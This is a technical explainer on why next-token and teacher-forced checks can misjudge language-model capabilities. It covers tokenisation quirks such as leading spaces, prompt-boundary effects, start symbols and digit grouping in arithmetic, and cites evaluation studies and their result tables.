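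Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a strict version of the problem in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard dataset. A second model judged that about 33% of the replies agreed with the reference answer, but only 0.5% of those replies reproduced the reference string exactly.

On another dataset, 51% of replies agreed with the reference, and 35.7% of those matched it exactly. The degree to which a strict check understates a model therefore depends heavily on the prompts. These figures don't isolate first-token errors, because they compare complete strings and so also count replies that began as expected and differed only later.

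Instruction-tuned models are especially likely to begin with words other than the answer, as in "My answer is C". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores on multiple-choice questions badly misrepresent the text these models write. It describes the scores as especially unreliable on sensitive topics, where a model is likely to refuse.

When the answer comes at the end of a worked solution, the first token can have almost no effect on whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Gemma4-31B-it to start its solutions to school mathematics problems with different tokens. The model gave the most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003, but its accuracy was nearly the same with either. The version without instruction tuning was more sensitive to the first token, and its accuracy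 fell from 70.0% to 55.3%.

Showing the model solved examples in the desired format can reduce the problem. Hernandez and colleagues put seven examples before each prompt when estimating their maps, to make the expected answer more likely than other plausible continuations. But the check then measures what the model does when given examples, so a researcher who studies prompts without them can't rely on the result.

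Another way is to let the model write a response and then find where its answer begins. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", and read the probability distribution at the first token with content. They compute a confidence score from the 100 most probable tokens in that distribution, which is high if most of the probability is on one token.

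The test used two sets of factual questions and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is useful for predicting errors but a poor substitute for a capability check. Gabriel and Wang point out that the score can't be expected to catch falsehoods that the model holds confidently. An uninformative first token would also make the score misleading, since a model that is sure of "University" but unsure of everything after it would score highly. Their rule doesn't cover titles or articles, so a researcher would have to extend it to handle "President Lincoln".

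### Teacher forcing

If the first token is unreliable, the obvious next step is to look at the rest of the answer. The usual method is teacher forcing, which scores each later token with the correct earlier tokens already supplied. Take the question "Where does Mike work?", which Liu and colleagues use as an example, with the expected answer "Illinois Institute of Technology":

1. Append the whole expected answer to the question and run the model once on the combined text.
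2. At the end of the question, read the probability and rank of " Illinois".
3. At " Illinois", read the probability and rank of " Institute". The model has " Illinois" in front of it here even if it would have written something else.
4. Continue in the same way for " of" and " Technology".

The result might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Token scored | Answer tokens already supplied | Probability | Rank |
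|---|---|---|---|
| " Illinois" | none | 0.01 | 40 |
| " Institute" | Illinois | 0.60 | 0 |
| " of" | Illinois Institute | 0.99 | 0 |
| " Technology" | Illinois Institute of | 0.97 | 0 |

Three of the four tokens have the best possible rank, 0, so the token accuracy is 75%. But the probability of the whole string is 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.6%. If the model generated the answer itself, it would almost certainly produce a different employer. The `test_prompt` function in TransformerLens prints one rank per token for a multi-token answer, and a reader skimming the list could easily mistake three zeros out of four for a success.

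In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens instead, so a wrong start affects everything after it. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that errors can't build up under teacher forcing, because every step starts from the correct text.

Teacher forcing is sound in itself. The product of its probabilities is exactly the chain-rule probability of the supplied spelling. If every token, including the first, has rank 0, greedy generation will produce the answer, because at each step the model picks the token that teacher forcing would have supplied. The error is to give credit for later tokens when an earlier one has failed.

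Research on model editing, which changes a model so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, shows how much difference this can make. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B with five editing methods and tested it on 3,000 questions. They measured the proportion of tokens that matched the target under teacher forcing and under free generation, each with the bare question and with task instructions before it.

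| Editing method | Bare question, forced | Bare question, free | With instructions, forced | With instructions, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.800 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.851 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.786 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.838 | 0.592 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.412 | 0.036 |

A perfect forced score guarantees a perfect free score. The gap between the two tends to widen as the forced score falls, and for GRACE with instructions nearly all the apparent success disappears. Yang and colleagues conclude that nobody should use teacher forcing for testing. That goes too far for a capability check, since a researcher can multiply the probabilities or require rank 0 for every token, but it's good advice for anyone who averages over tokens.

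Teacher forcing also hides whether the model would stop. When Yang and colleagues let the FT-M model generate freely from the bare question and cut its output at the length of the target, a judge model marked every answer as correct, but only 20.2% passed when the model ran until it stopped by itself. In one of their examples, a model answers "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then keeps repeating the name. Someone who only wants to know whether the model can retrieve the name might reasonably accept that answer.

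### What the rank of a later token can show

Later tokens in an answer tend to have good ranks because the earlier ones make them easy to predict. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Massachusetts", after which "Institute of Technology" is likely whatever the question was. Their measurements on ZsRE support this. The model's teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% where its own reply agreed with the reference answer and 37.6% where it disagreed. Token accuracy is therefore of little use as a capability check, since it barely separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't.

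The surrounding text can help in the same way. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that a model that hasn't learned a fact may still assign it a high probability because it fits the passage, so teacher forcing understates how hard the fact is to learn. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related training failure, in which the model learns to continue from the part of the answer it can see but not to make the difficult choice at the start.

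Measurements of both a model's internal layers and its output indicate that the first token of an answer is usually the hardest. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) measured how many layers it took for the right token to become the model's top prediction when it recalled a fact correctly. In Llama-3 8B this took about 20 layers for one-token answers and 25 for the first token of longer answers. Later tokens became the top prediction much earlier. Sok and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B is most uncertain at the first token of its answer. Its uncertainty there predicted whether the answer was correct nearly as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer, and much better than its uncertainty at the second or third token.

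These averages, however, don't hold for weak first tokens. In "University of Chicago", the third token identifies which university it is, so a good rank for " Chicago" is real evidence, unlike a good rank for "University" or " of". The token to check is the first one that distinguishes the expected answer from the other candidates.

A poor rank for a later token is often more informative than a good one. If " Chicago" is far down the list after "University of", the model has failed despite being given most of the answer. A later token can also rank poorly because the model favoured another acceptable continuation. If the expected answer is "New York City" and the model predicts the end of the sentence after "New York", " City" will rank poorly even though the model can answer correctly. The tokens ranked above it will usually show whether this has happened.

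A researcher can score the same token after a different question to find out whether a good rank comes from the question or from the supplied tokens. Suppose " Chicago" has a probability of 0.30 after "University of" when the question is about a University of Chicago graduate, and 0.03 when it is about other people. The tenfold difference must come from the person in the question. If " Institute" has a probability of 0.60 after " Illinois" when the question is about Mike, and 0.58 when it is about other people, its rank of 0 comes from the supplied tokens rather than from the question about Mike.

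Sok and colleagues used a similar control. For questions where the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates, they compared it with an incorrect token that began the same type of answer and was about equally probable as a first token. The models were more confident in the tokens that followed the correct one. Because the models rarely produced the correct first token on their own, this confidence is evidence that they recognise the answer, but not that they would have written it.

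## Leading spaces, capital letters and other spellings of one answer

A model may have several ways to begin even a short one-word answer. A tokeniser treats "Paris", " Paris", "paris" and " PARIS" as different strings, although they mean the same thing to a reader. A check that counts only one of them misses any probability the model gives to the other three.

### One word, several tokens

A leading space alone changes the token, as with "road" and " road". *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (2025) shows that, as a result, "hello world" and "world hello" have no tokens in common in ChatGPT's tokeniser.

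Capital letters add more versions of the same word. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 14 tokenisers, points out that Gemma-2's tokeniser has four separate tokens for versions of "hello".

Most words are rarer in capitals, so the version in capitals may take more tokens. If a tokeniser splits " PARIS" into " PAR" and "IS", a check of only the first token also counts other words in capitals that start with " PAR".

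Rabe and Dong (2026) observe in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokens for "strawberry" depend on special characters around the word as well as on spaces and capitals. Altıntaş and colleagues give the Italian example "d'Italia" ("of Italy"). Gemma-2's tokeniser splits it into "d", "'" and "Italia", but those of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 split it into "d", "'It" and "alia". In the second split, the country's name starts in the middle of a token, so a check on "Italia" or " Italia" would miss it.

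### Divided probability and the wrong variant

Suppose the prompt is "Which instrument did Miles Davis play? Answer:" and the model gives the next token these probabilities (the numbers are invented).

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " Trumpet" | 0.45 |
| " trumpet" | 0.35 |
| " The" | 0.12 |
| "trumpet" | 0.0001 |
| all others | 0.0799 |

The model divides its probability between two acceptable variants, " trumpet" at 0.35 and " Trumpet" at 0.45. A researcher who checks only " trumpet" records 0.35 instead of the combined 0.80, and top-1 accuracy counts the prompt as a failure because " Trumpet" ranks higher.

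A researcher who checks the probability of "trumpet", with no leading space, gets 0.0001 for a different reason. The prompt doesn't end with a space, so this token would produce "Answer:trumpet", and the model correctly assigns that a low probability.

When a model splits its probability between several spellings of an answer, checking only one of them can miss a large part of the total, but seldom all of it. Adding the variants' probabilities together recovers the missing part. Checking a spelling the model is unlikely to produce can miss nearly all of the probability, and the fix is to check the token it is likely to produce. Both errors usually show up in a list of the most likely tokens, such as the ten that `test_prompt` prints, because the missing variant is near the top.

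Neither fix works if the prompt makes every variant of the right answer unlikely. A space at the end of the prompt can do this.

### The prompt-boundary problem

Vieira and colleagues demonstrate the problem with GPT-2 and a proverb. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98 and goes on to write "one-eyed man is king". With one more space at the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" is 0.0000005, about two million times lower, and GPT-2's most likely continuation begins "ills of the world". This happens as follows:

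1. In the training text, the tokeniser joined each space to the following word, so GPT-2 saw " one" as a single token, number 530.
2. When a prompt ends in a space, there is no following word to join it to, and the tokeniser makes the space a token of its own, number 220.
3. To write "one" after that, GPT-2 needs the token without a space, number 505.
4. The tokeniser doesn't use 220 and 505 to spell " one", so GPT-2 has learned to give 505 almost no probability in this position.

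A lone space is therefore evidence that the next word isn't "one", because the tokeniser would have joined them.

For a reader, the extra space changes nothing. The chain rule says the same when applied to characters:

$p(\text{" one"} \mid x) = p(\text{" "} \mid x) \times p(\text{"one"} \mid x, \text{" "})$

Neither factor on the right can exceed 1, so if the left side is at least 0.98, the probability of "one" after the space must also be at least 0.98. Token probabilities read after a trailing space break this rule.

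The logit difference cancels many other losses, but not this one. Vieira and colleagues define the problem through the same kind of comparison, as a change in the relative probability of two continuations when their shared beginning, such as a space, is moved into the prompt. Without the trailing space in the prompt, " one" is far more likely than " ills", but with it "ills" is more likely than "one".

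The formal explanation is the result from Phan and colleagues that a perfectly trained model gives non-canonical token sequences zero probability. A sequence is non-canonical if converting it to text and tokenising that text again gives a different one:

$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(t_1, \ldots, t_i)) \ne (t_1, \ldots, t_i)$

The proverb with its trailing space is a canonical token sequence, but adding "one" makes it non-canonical, because the tokeniser would have encoded the space and the word together as " one". GPT-2 gives "one" a probability of 0.0000005 here, close to the theoretical prediction of zero.

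Phan and colleagues' simplest example is a text made only of the letters A and B, with the tokens "A", "B" and "AA". The tokeniser always takes the longest token that fits. The token after "A" is always "B", because the tokeniser would have joined two As into "AA". Suppose the letter B follows the letter A half the time in the text. The correct probability of B after the prompt "A" is then 0.5, but a perfectly trained model gives 1. More training data doesn't help, because the model already predicts the tokenised text correctly.

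### Prompts that end inside a token

In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse recent open models perform when a prompt ends inside a token. They asked each model to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. This beginning stopped either at a token boundary or after a complete word or punctuation mark that was part of a longer token.

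A prompt that ends inside a token can look natural. Chinese has no spaces between words, and between 14% and 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. In German, a tokeniser may cut "Eigelb" (egg yolk) into " E", "igel" and "b", so a prompt that stops after " Ei" (egg) ends inside a token.

| Qwen3-32B's accuracy | Prompt ends at a token boundary | Prompt ends inside a token |
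|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.92% | 15.36% |
| German | 89.45% | 16.43% |
| Code | 88.48% | 5.05% |

A model like this can easily repeat a sentence, so anyone who took the right-hand column at face value would wrongly conclude that it can't. *Practical consequences of tokenization details* quotes a writer who found a similar problem with chess. Open models played much worse when the list of moves ended in a space ("1. e4 e5 2. ") than when it ended at the full stop.

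Xu and colleagues found that larger models did no better in their tests and often did worse. They suggest this is because larger models fit the tokeniser more closely, which agrees with Phan and colleagues' result.

English prompts mostly avoid ending inside a token, because tokenisers usually split text before each space. A prompt that ends in a complete word, with no space after it, therefore ends at a token boundary. But tokenisers like the one in *SuperBPE* (2025) have tokens that span several words, so even an English prompt could end inside a token. Italian also uses spaces, but a prompt that ends in "d'" would cut Llama 3.2's token "'It" in two.

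Deleting a trailing space fixes the problem it causes. If the prompt has to end inside a token, a technique called token healing removes the prompt's last token and then allows only next tokens that begin with the removed text. This restores " one" in the proverb, but removing one token isn't always enough. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2 completes "Hello, worl" as "Hello, worlwide", and token healing doesn't fix it.

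With token healing, Qwen3-32B repeated 99.08% of the Chinese examples correctly, 83.16% of the German and 94.09% of the code. An exact method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) considers every canonical token sequence that could cover the end of the prompt, and reached 100% on all three. Both methods change the tokens the model reads, so a researcher who uses one for the capability check should run the later search for a mechanism on the same tokens.

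### The space before an answer letter

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of one space in ordinary multiple-choice tests. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the next-token probabilities of the option letters. Some published studies add a space after the colon and read the probability of "A", while others leave it out and read the probability of " A".

There are reasons to use either "A" or " A". The letters in the list of options have no leading space, so "A" is the same token as the label in the list. But tokenising "Answer: A" as a whole produces the token " A".

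The tests covered 15 open models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters and used MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions from 57 fields. All 15 models scored higher with " A", by about one percentage point on average, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, "A" | Accuracy, " A" | Calibration error, "A" | Calibration error, " A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
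| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17 | 71.31 | 2.18 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 |

The choice also changes which model comes first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads with "A", and Qwen 2.5 72B leads with " A".

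Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error was lower with " A" for 12 of the 15 models. This matters for any check that sets a threshold on probability, since a badly calibrated model can pass because it is overconfident or fail because it is underconfident.

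They also ran the models on five other datasets: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. Across the 75 combinations of model and dataset, " A" did better in 74 and tied in one, although many of the differences were too small to be significant.

The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute it to HellaSwag in their text, but their full results list it under TruthfulQA (63.3 to 75.0) and show a rise from 76.7 to 78.0 for HellaSwag. They probably named the wrong dataset in the text, since Llama 3.1 70B also gained almost ten points on TruthfulQA. Some smaller models did gain a lot on HellaSwag, such as Gemma 3 4B, which rose from 37.3 to 46.9.

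These effects are far smaller than the factor of two million in the proverb, probably because the test only ranks the option letters against each other. A trailing space that lowers all their probabilities by a similar factor therefore does little harm. It could do much more harm to a check that uses the raw probability of the correct letter.

With Llama 3.1 8B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied the MMLU prompt to see whether the effect would go away.

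| Prompt | Accuracy, "A" | Accuracy, " A" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Five solved examples first | 63.90 | 65.78 |
| Options before the question | 44.52 | 48.02 |
| Questions in Chinese | 47.6 | 51.9 |
| Space before each letter in the list | 61.89 | 63.25 |
| Options numbered 1 to 4 | 62.21 | 62.21 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 69.64 | 70.11 |

The numbered options show no effect because Llama 3.1's tokeniser keeps the space before a number as a separate token. Both versions then give the model the same tokens, so the scores have to be identical.

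The accuracy gain is not significant after step-by-step reasoning, because the reasoning has usually made the answer clear and the letter easy to pick. The calibration error still fell from 6.36 to 3.75.

*OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, recommends a space before each letter in the list so that the label and the final answer are the same token. For Llama 3.1 8B, this match brought no benefit. " A" scored 63.25 with it (the row with a space before each letter) and 63.93 without it. Keeping the space together with the answer letter seems to matter more than matching the list.

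### What such a gap means for "can"

Moving the space doesn't change how much chemistry Llama 3.1 8B knows. If the capability in question is knowledge, the two scores measure the same thing, and the one with " A" is the better estimate because it uses the tokens that normally appear in the model's input. That reason holds whatever the scores are. Trying several formats and keeping the highest score, however, could overstate the model's knowledge, because some formats will do well by luck.

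The gap can change whether a model passes a capability check, depending on the threshold. On HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B scores 46.8% with "A" and 52.8% with " A". A researcher who requires 50% would reject the model with "A" and accept it with " A", but one who requires only a score clearly above the 25% expected from guessing would accept it with either. GPT Neo's gain on MMLU is statistically significant, but both its scores are below 25%, so neither format gives any sign of the capability.

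The format also affects which prompts remain when a researcher keeps only those the model gets right. Llama 3.1 8B's gain of 2.46 points on MMLU is a net gain of about 345 questions. At least that many changed from wrong to right, and probably more, since some may have changed the other way.

### Start symbols and silent spaces

A researcher can choose the right variant and still read the wrong token, because some tokenisers add to a string before splitting it. *I blame the tokenizer*, a programmer's blog post, reports that Llama 2's tokeniser puts a start symbol, token 1, in front of every string and also inserts a space, so the string "a" becomes tokens 1 and 263.

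Code that tokenises each answer separately and takes the first token will then read token 1 for every answer, a first-token collision across the whole dataset. The probability of token 1 is likely to be close to zero on every prompt, and the logit difference between any two answers is exactly zero.

Even with the start symbol switched off, the tokeniser still inserts a space before the string, so "hello" becomes token 22172, which is " hello". That token is right after "Answer:" but wrong directly after an opening quotation mark or bracket. Sometimes the space becomes a separate token. A globe emoji, for example, becomes token 29871 (the space) followed by token 31494 (the emoji), so code that takes the first token gets only the space. Llama 3's tokeniser doesn't insert a space, so code written for one generation of Llama may fail on the next.

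The programmer's workaround uses the emoji, which never joins with anything else in Llama 2's vocabulary. The code puts the emoji in front of the string, tokenises the result and drops the first two tokens.

Prompts that a program assembles from pieces can go wrong in the same way. In an example from hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, one program tokenises the start symbol and the instruction tag after it separately, and another tokenises them as one string. The tag's opening bracket becomes token 518 in the first program and 29961 in the second. Both tokens print as a bracket, so the mismatch is easy to overlook.

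TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a page of annotated source code, tells users to switch off the start symbol when they tokenise a fragment of a larger prompt. Forgetting to do so is the usual cause of off-by-one position errors. The page also warns that tokenising a whole prompt may give different tokens from tokenising its parts separately.

A safer procedure never tokenises the answer by itself:

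1. Tokenise the prompt.
2. Tokenise the prompt and the answer as one string, with a space between them if one belongs there.
3. Check that the second list of tokens begins with the whole of the first list.
4. Read the next token in the second list.

Any start symbol or inserted space is now at the beginning of both lists, where it does not affect the comparison. If step 3 fails, the prompt ends inside a token, and the researcher should change the end of the prompt before measuring anything. In the proverb with a trailing space, for example, the first list ends with token 220, but the second has token 530 in that position.

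### Capital letters

There seems to be little direct evidence on how much capital letters in the answer distort next-token checks. The closest recent studies change the model's input rather than the answer.

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the capitalisation of the input to nine text models and four models that also process images. They put the correct answer in capitals or alternating capitals wherever it appeared, and the surrounding text in lower case. This increased attention to the answer in every text model without a reasoning phase, meaning that the model gave the answer's tokens more weight when combining information from the input.

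Capitalisation sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and alternating capitals could make it worse. Capitalisation mattered less in the text models that reason before answering. Changing the capitals usually changes the tokens too, so it's hard to say how much of the effect comes from emphasis and how much from tokenisation.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers, and tested them on questions with spelling mistakes, typing errors and other alterations. The model with the TokenMonster tokeniser lost 17% of its accuracy on average, compared with 24% across all the models. TokenMonster converts "Google" to "google" and treats "hello" the same with or without a leading space, and the researchers suspect that this consistency explains the result. But TokenMonster also differs from the other tokenisers in how it builds its vocabulary and cuts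 text, and the average covers many kinds of alteration, so the 17% isn't an estimate of the effect of capitals.

For now, a researcher has to measure the effect on their own prompts. Comparing the probabilities of " Trumpet" and " trumpet" on a few dozen of them will show whether " trumpet" is probable enough to matter. If it is, adding solved examples with lower-case answers to the prompt should shift most of the probability to " trumpet", but the check then applies only to prompts that include such examples.

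## How digits are grouped in numbers

When the answer is a number, the tokeniser determines how many digits the first token contains. For the answer 7257, that token is "7" in some models and "725" in others, so the same capability check tests different arithmetic in different models.

### The schemes in use

Digit chunking is the way a tokeniser groups the digits of a number into tokens. The table shows how the main schemes split 1234567.

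| Scheme | Tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen |
| Groups of three from the left | 123 456 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, OpenAI's open-weight models, OLMo 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1 234 567 | Trinity Large |
| Irregular groups | depends on the number | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Chinchilla, Claude 2.1 |

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists the digit-grouping schemes of most of the older models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) covers Qwen, the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models.

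Byte-pair encoding with no special rule for digits groups them irregularly. Frequent numbers get their own tokens and their neighbours may not, so 710 can be one token while 711 is two. Two four-digit numbers can also split in different places, so a next-token check can test a different number of digits from one prompt to the next.

Models in the same family can group digits differently. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 uses groups of three. The first OLMo used irregular groups, and OLMo 3 uses groups of three. The safest way to identify a model's scheme is to print the tokens of a few answers of different lengths.

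When digits are grouped from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. The token "473" means 473 when it stands alone, 4,730 at the start of 4738 and 47,300 at the start of a five-digit number. Dietz and Klakow (2025) encountered this in *IGC* when they built a calculator module into Llama 3.1 8B. The module had serious problems when it aligned numbers by the last digit, which they solved by aligning numbers by the first digit instead.

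Grouping digits from the right avoids this problem, because the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for choosing this method.

### One sum under three schemes

Take the sum 4738 + 2519 = 7257. On paper it goes as follows:

1. Units: 8 + 9 = 17, so write 7 and carry 1.
2. Tens: 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, with nothing to carry.
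3. Hundreds: 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
4. Thousands: 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

A language model writes the answer starting from the leftmost digit, so its first token has to account for carries from columns it hasn't written yet.

| Scheme | 4738 | 2519 | 7257 | First token of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 4 7 3 8 | 2 5 1 9 | 7 2 5 7 | 7 |
| Groups from the left | 473 8 | 251 9 | 725 7 | 725 |
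| Groups from the right | 4 738 | 2 519 | 7 257 | 7 |

When each digit is a separate token, the model needs the two thousands digits and the carry from the hundreds to predict the first token of the answer. Since 7 + 5 is already more than 9, the tens and units can't change that carry. A model that rounded the sum to 4700 + 2500 = 7200 would get the first token right.

Rounding can fail when the hundreds digits add up to exactly 9, because a carry from the tens then changes the thousands digit. For example, 4738 + 2261 is 6999, but 4738 + 2262 is 7000. With random digits, the hundreds add up to 9 in one sum out of ten. In the rest, the top two digits of each number determine the first token, so the check mostly tests rough magnitude.

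When digits are grouped from the left, the model has to produce "725" in one step. The first tokens of the two numbers, 473 and 251, add up to 724, and the carry from 8 + 9 makes it 725. The first token therefore depends on all eight digits of the question and on both carries, and only the final 7 is left untested.

When digits are grouped from the right, the first token is still "7" and needs the same carry as with single digits. But the model then has to produce the other three digits at once, as the second token, "257".

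A first token of "7" fits a thousand four-digit answers, from 7000 to 7999, so a model could be wrong by 742 and still pass. A first token of "725" fits only ten, from 7250 to 7259. If a model that uses single-digit tokens passes the check with a probability of 0.95, and one that groups digits from the left passes with a probability of 0.60, a researcher can't conclude that the first is better at addition.

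Adding up the probabilities of the hundred tokens from "700" to "799" in the second model makes the two more comparable. The total is the probability that the answer starts with a 7 and has at least three digits, which is close to what the probability of "7" measures in the first model.

Grouping digits from the right also makes the number of digits in the first token depend on the answer's length. The first token contains one digit of a four-digit answer, two of a five-digit answer, three of a six-digit answer and one of a seven-digit answer. First-token accuracy could therefore fall as answers grow from four to six digits and recover at seven, even if the model's ability to add only declined with length.

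### Where the number ends, and where it starts

Even if the first token is correct, the model may go on to produce a number of the wrong length. With single-digit tokens, "7" could be the complete answer or the start of 72 or 72,570. With three-digit groups formed from the right, "7" could start a number of one, four or seven digits, but not 72,570, which starts with the token "72". With groups formed from the left, "725" could be the complete answer or the start of 7257 or a longer number. The first token's probability includes all of these possibilities, just as the probability of " cat" includes longer words that start with that token.

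Some tokenisers, such as those of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, encode the space before a number as a separate token. If the prompt ends in "Answer:" and the expected answer is " 7257", a check on the first token measures only how likely the model is to write a space.

The fix is to end the prompt with the space that comes before the number. This is correct if the tokeniser keeps the space and the number separate, even though a trailing space caused serious problems in the proverb about the one-eyed man.

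### How much a model computes before its first token

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that digit chunking affects how a model learns as well as how a researcher reads its score. A model learns by predicting one token at a time, so the size of the token determines how much it must work out in one step. A random guess at a three-digit answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right whether the answer is one token or three, but single-digit tokens divide the task into three steps with a 1 in 10 chance each.

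They tested this on small four-layer models trained from scratch to add three-digit numbers. Some models read and wrote each number digit by digit, some read and wrote it whole, and others read one form and wrote the other. The table gives the share of completely correct answers, averaged over the five best checkpoints (saved versions of the model) in each condition.

| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Correct answers |
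|---|---|---|
| single digits | single digits | 100.0% |
| whole | single digits | 98.6% |
| single digits | whole | 98.9% |
| whole | whole | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer matters and the form of the question hardly does. Their training curves support this, since the models that wrote single digits learned the task much more reliably. The best checkpoints support it less clearly, because the two mixed conditions perform almost equally.

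Stronger evidence comes from simple classifiers trained to read the answer's three digits from the model's internal state at the equals sign. In models that wrote one digit at a time, the classifiers could read only the first digit to be written, and their accuracy on the other two was near chance. In models that wrote whole numbers at once, they could read all three digits by the last layer.

If larger models behave the same way, a first-token check on a model with single-digit tokens gives no information about the later digits because the model hasn't worked them out yet. A search for the mechanism at that position would also find only the part that produces the first digit. However, the smaller models wrote their answers backwards, units first, so no digit depended on a later one. A model that writes the thousands first has to work out something about the carries in advance.

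A model can produce a whole number as one token and still compute its digits separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to one digit position. In one illustration, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, and the researchers replace the activity of its "units" neurons with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The answer becomes 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773.

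Across 200 pairs of sums, this kind of replacement produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The probability of "578" therefore seems to combine at least three partly independent results, and it is impossible to tell from a low value alone which of them went wrong.

The model solved all of these sums, which had no carries. Gemma 2 9B, which tokenises each digit separately, solved 98.5%. The way digits are grouped makes little difference to the score on sums this easy.

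### First, last and middle digits

Multiplication provides the clearest early demonstration that a first digit can mislead. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) gave each of three models two solved examples and a new product to complete. They ran each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and measured its average confidence in the correct digit. These are the results for five-digit by five-digit products.

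| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The first digit of a product can depend on every digit of the numbers being multiplied. For example, the square of 3162 is 9,998,244, but the square of 3163 is 10,004,569. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it should be much easier for a system that multiplies. The models were instead more accurate on the first digit than on the last.

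Gambardella and colleagues think the models round the factors. For 592 × 392, a model could compute 600 × 400 = 240,000 and get the first digit of 232,064 right without doing the exact multiplication. A first-token check would give Llama 2-13B a score of 0.86 on a task it almost certainly can't do.

It's harder to explain why supplying the earlier digits helps with the last one, since calculating the last digit doesn't require them. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the model's internal state differs after correct and incorrect digits, and that the model tends to make further errors after incorrect ones.

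A simpler reason may account for part of the gain. On 592 × 392, both Llama models most often ended the answer after five digits, one too few. Supplying five correct digits may make it clearer that one more should follow. With only ten problems for each combination of lengths, the data can't separate the two explanations.

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy at each digit position in the answers to multiplication problems. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,480 to 64,800 multiplications, with spaces between the digits so that each was a separate token. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits but fell to about 10% in the middle, which is what guessing would give.

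Their explanation is that some digits of a product have a shortcut. For each position they asked how often one could get the right digit from a few digits of the question, with all the others set to zero:

- For the last digit of 27 × 38, the 7 and the 8 are enough. They give 56, so the product ends in 6, and this shortcut always works.
- For the first digit, the leading digits are a good guide but not a perfect one. In 93 × 47 they give 9 × 4 = 36, which suggests a first digit of 3, but the product is 4,371.
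- For the tens digit of 47 × 56 = 2,632, one needs the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42, the 4 from 4 × 6 = 24 and the 5 from 7 × 5 = 35. They add up to 13, so the digit is 3. Leaving out any of the three gives a wrong answer.

In longer products, the middle digits depend on more terms and carries, so no small set of digits predicts them well. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy at each digit position followed the quality of the best shortcuts available there.

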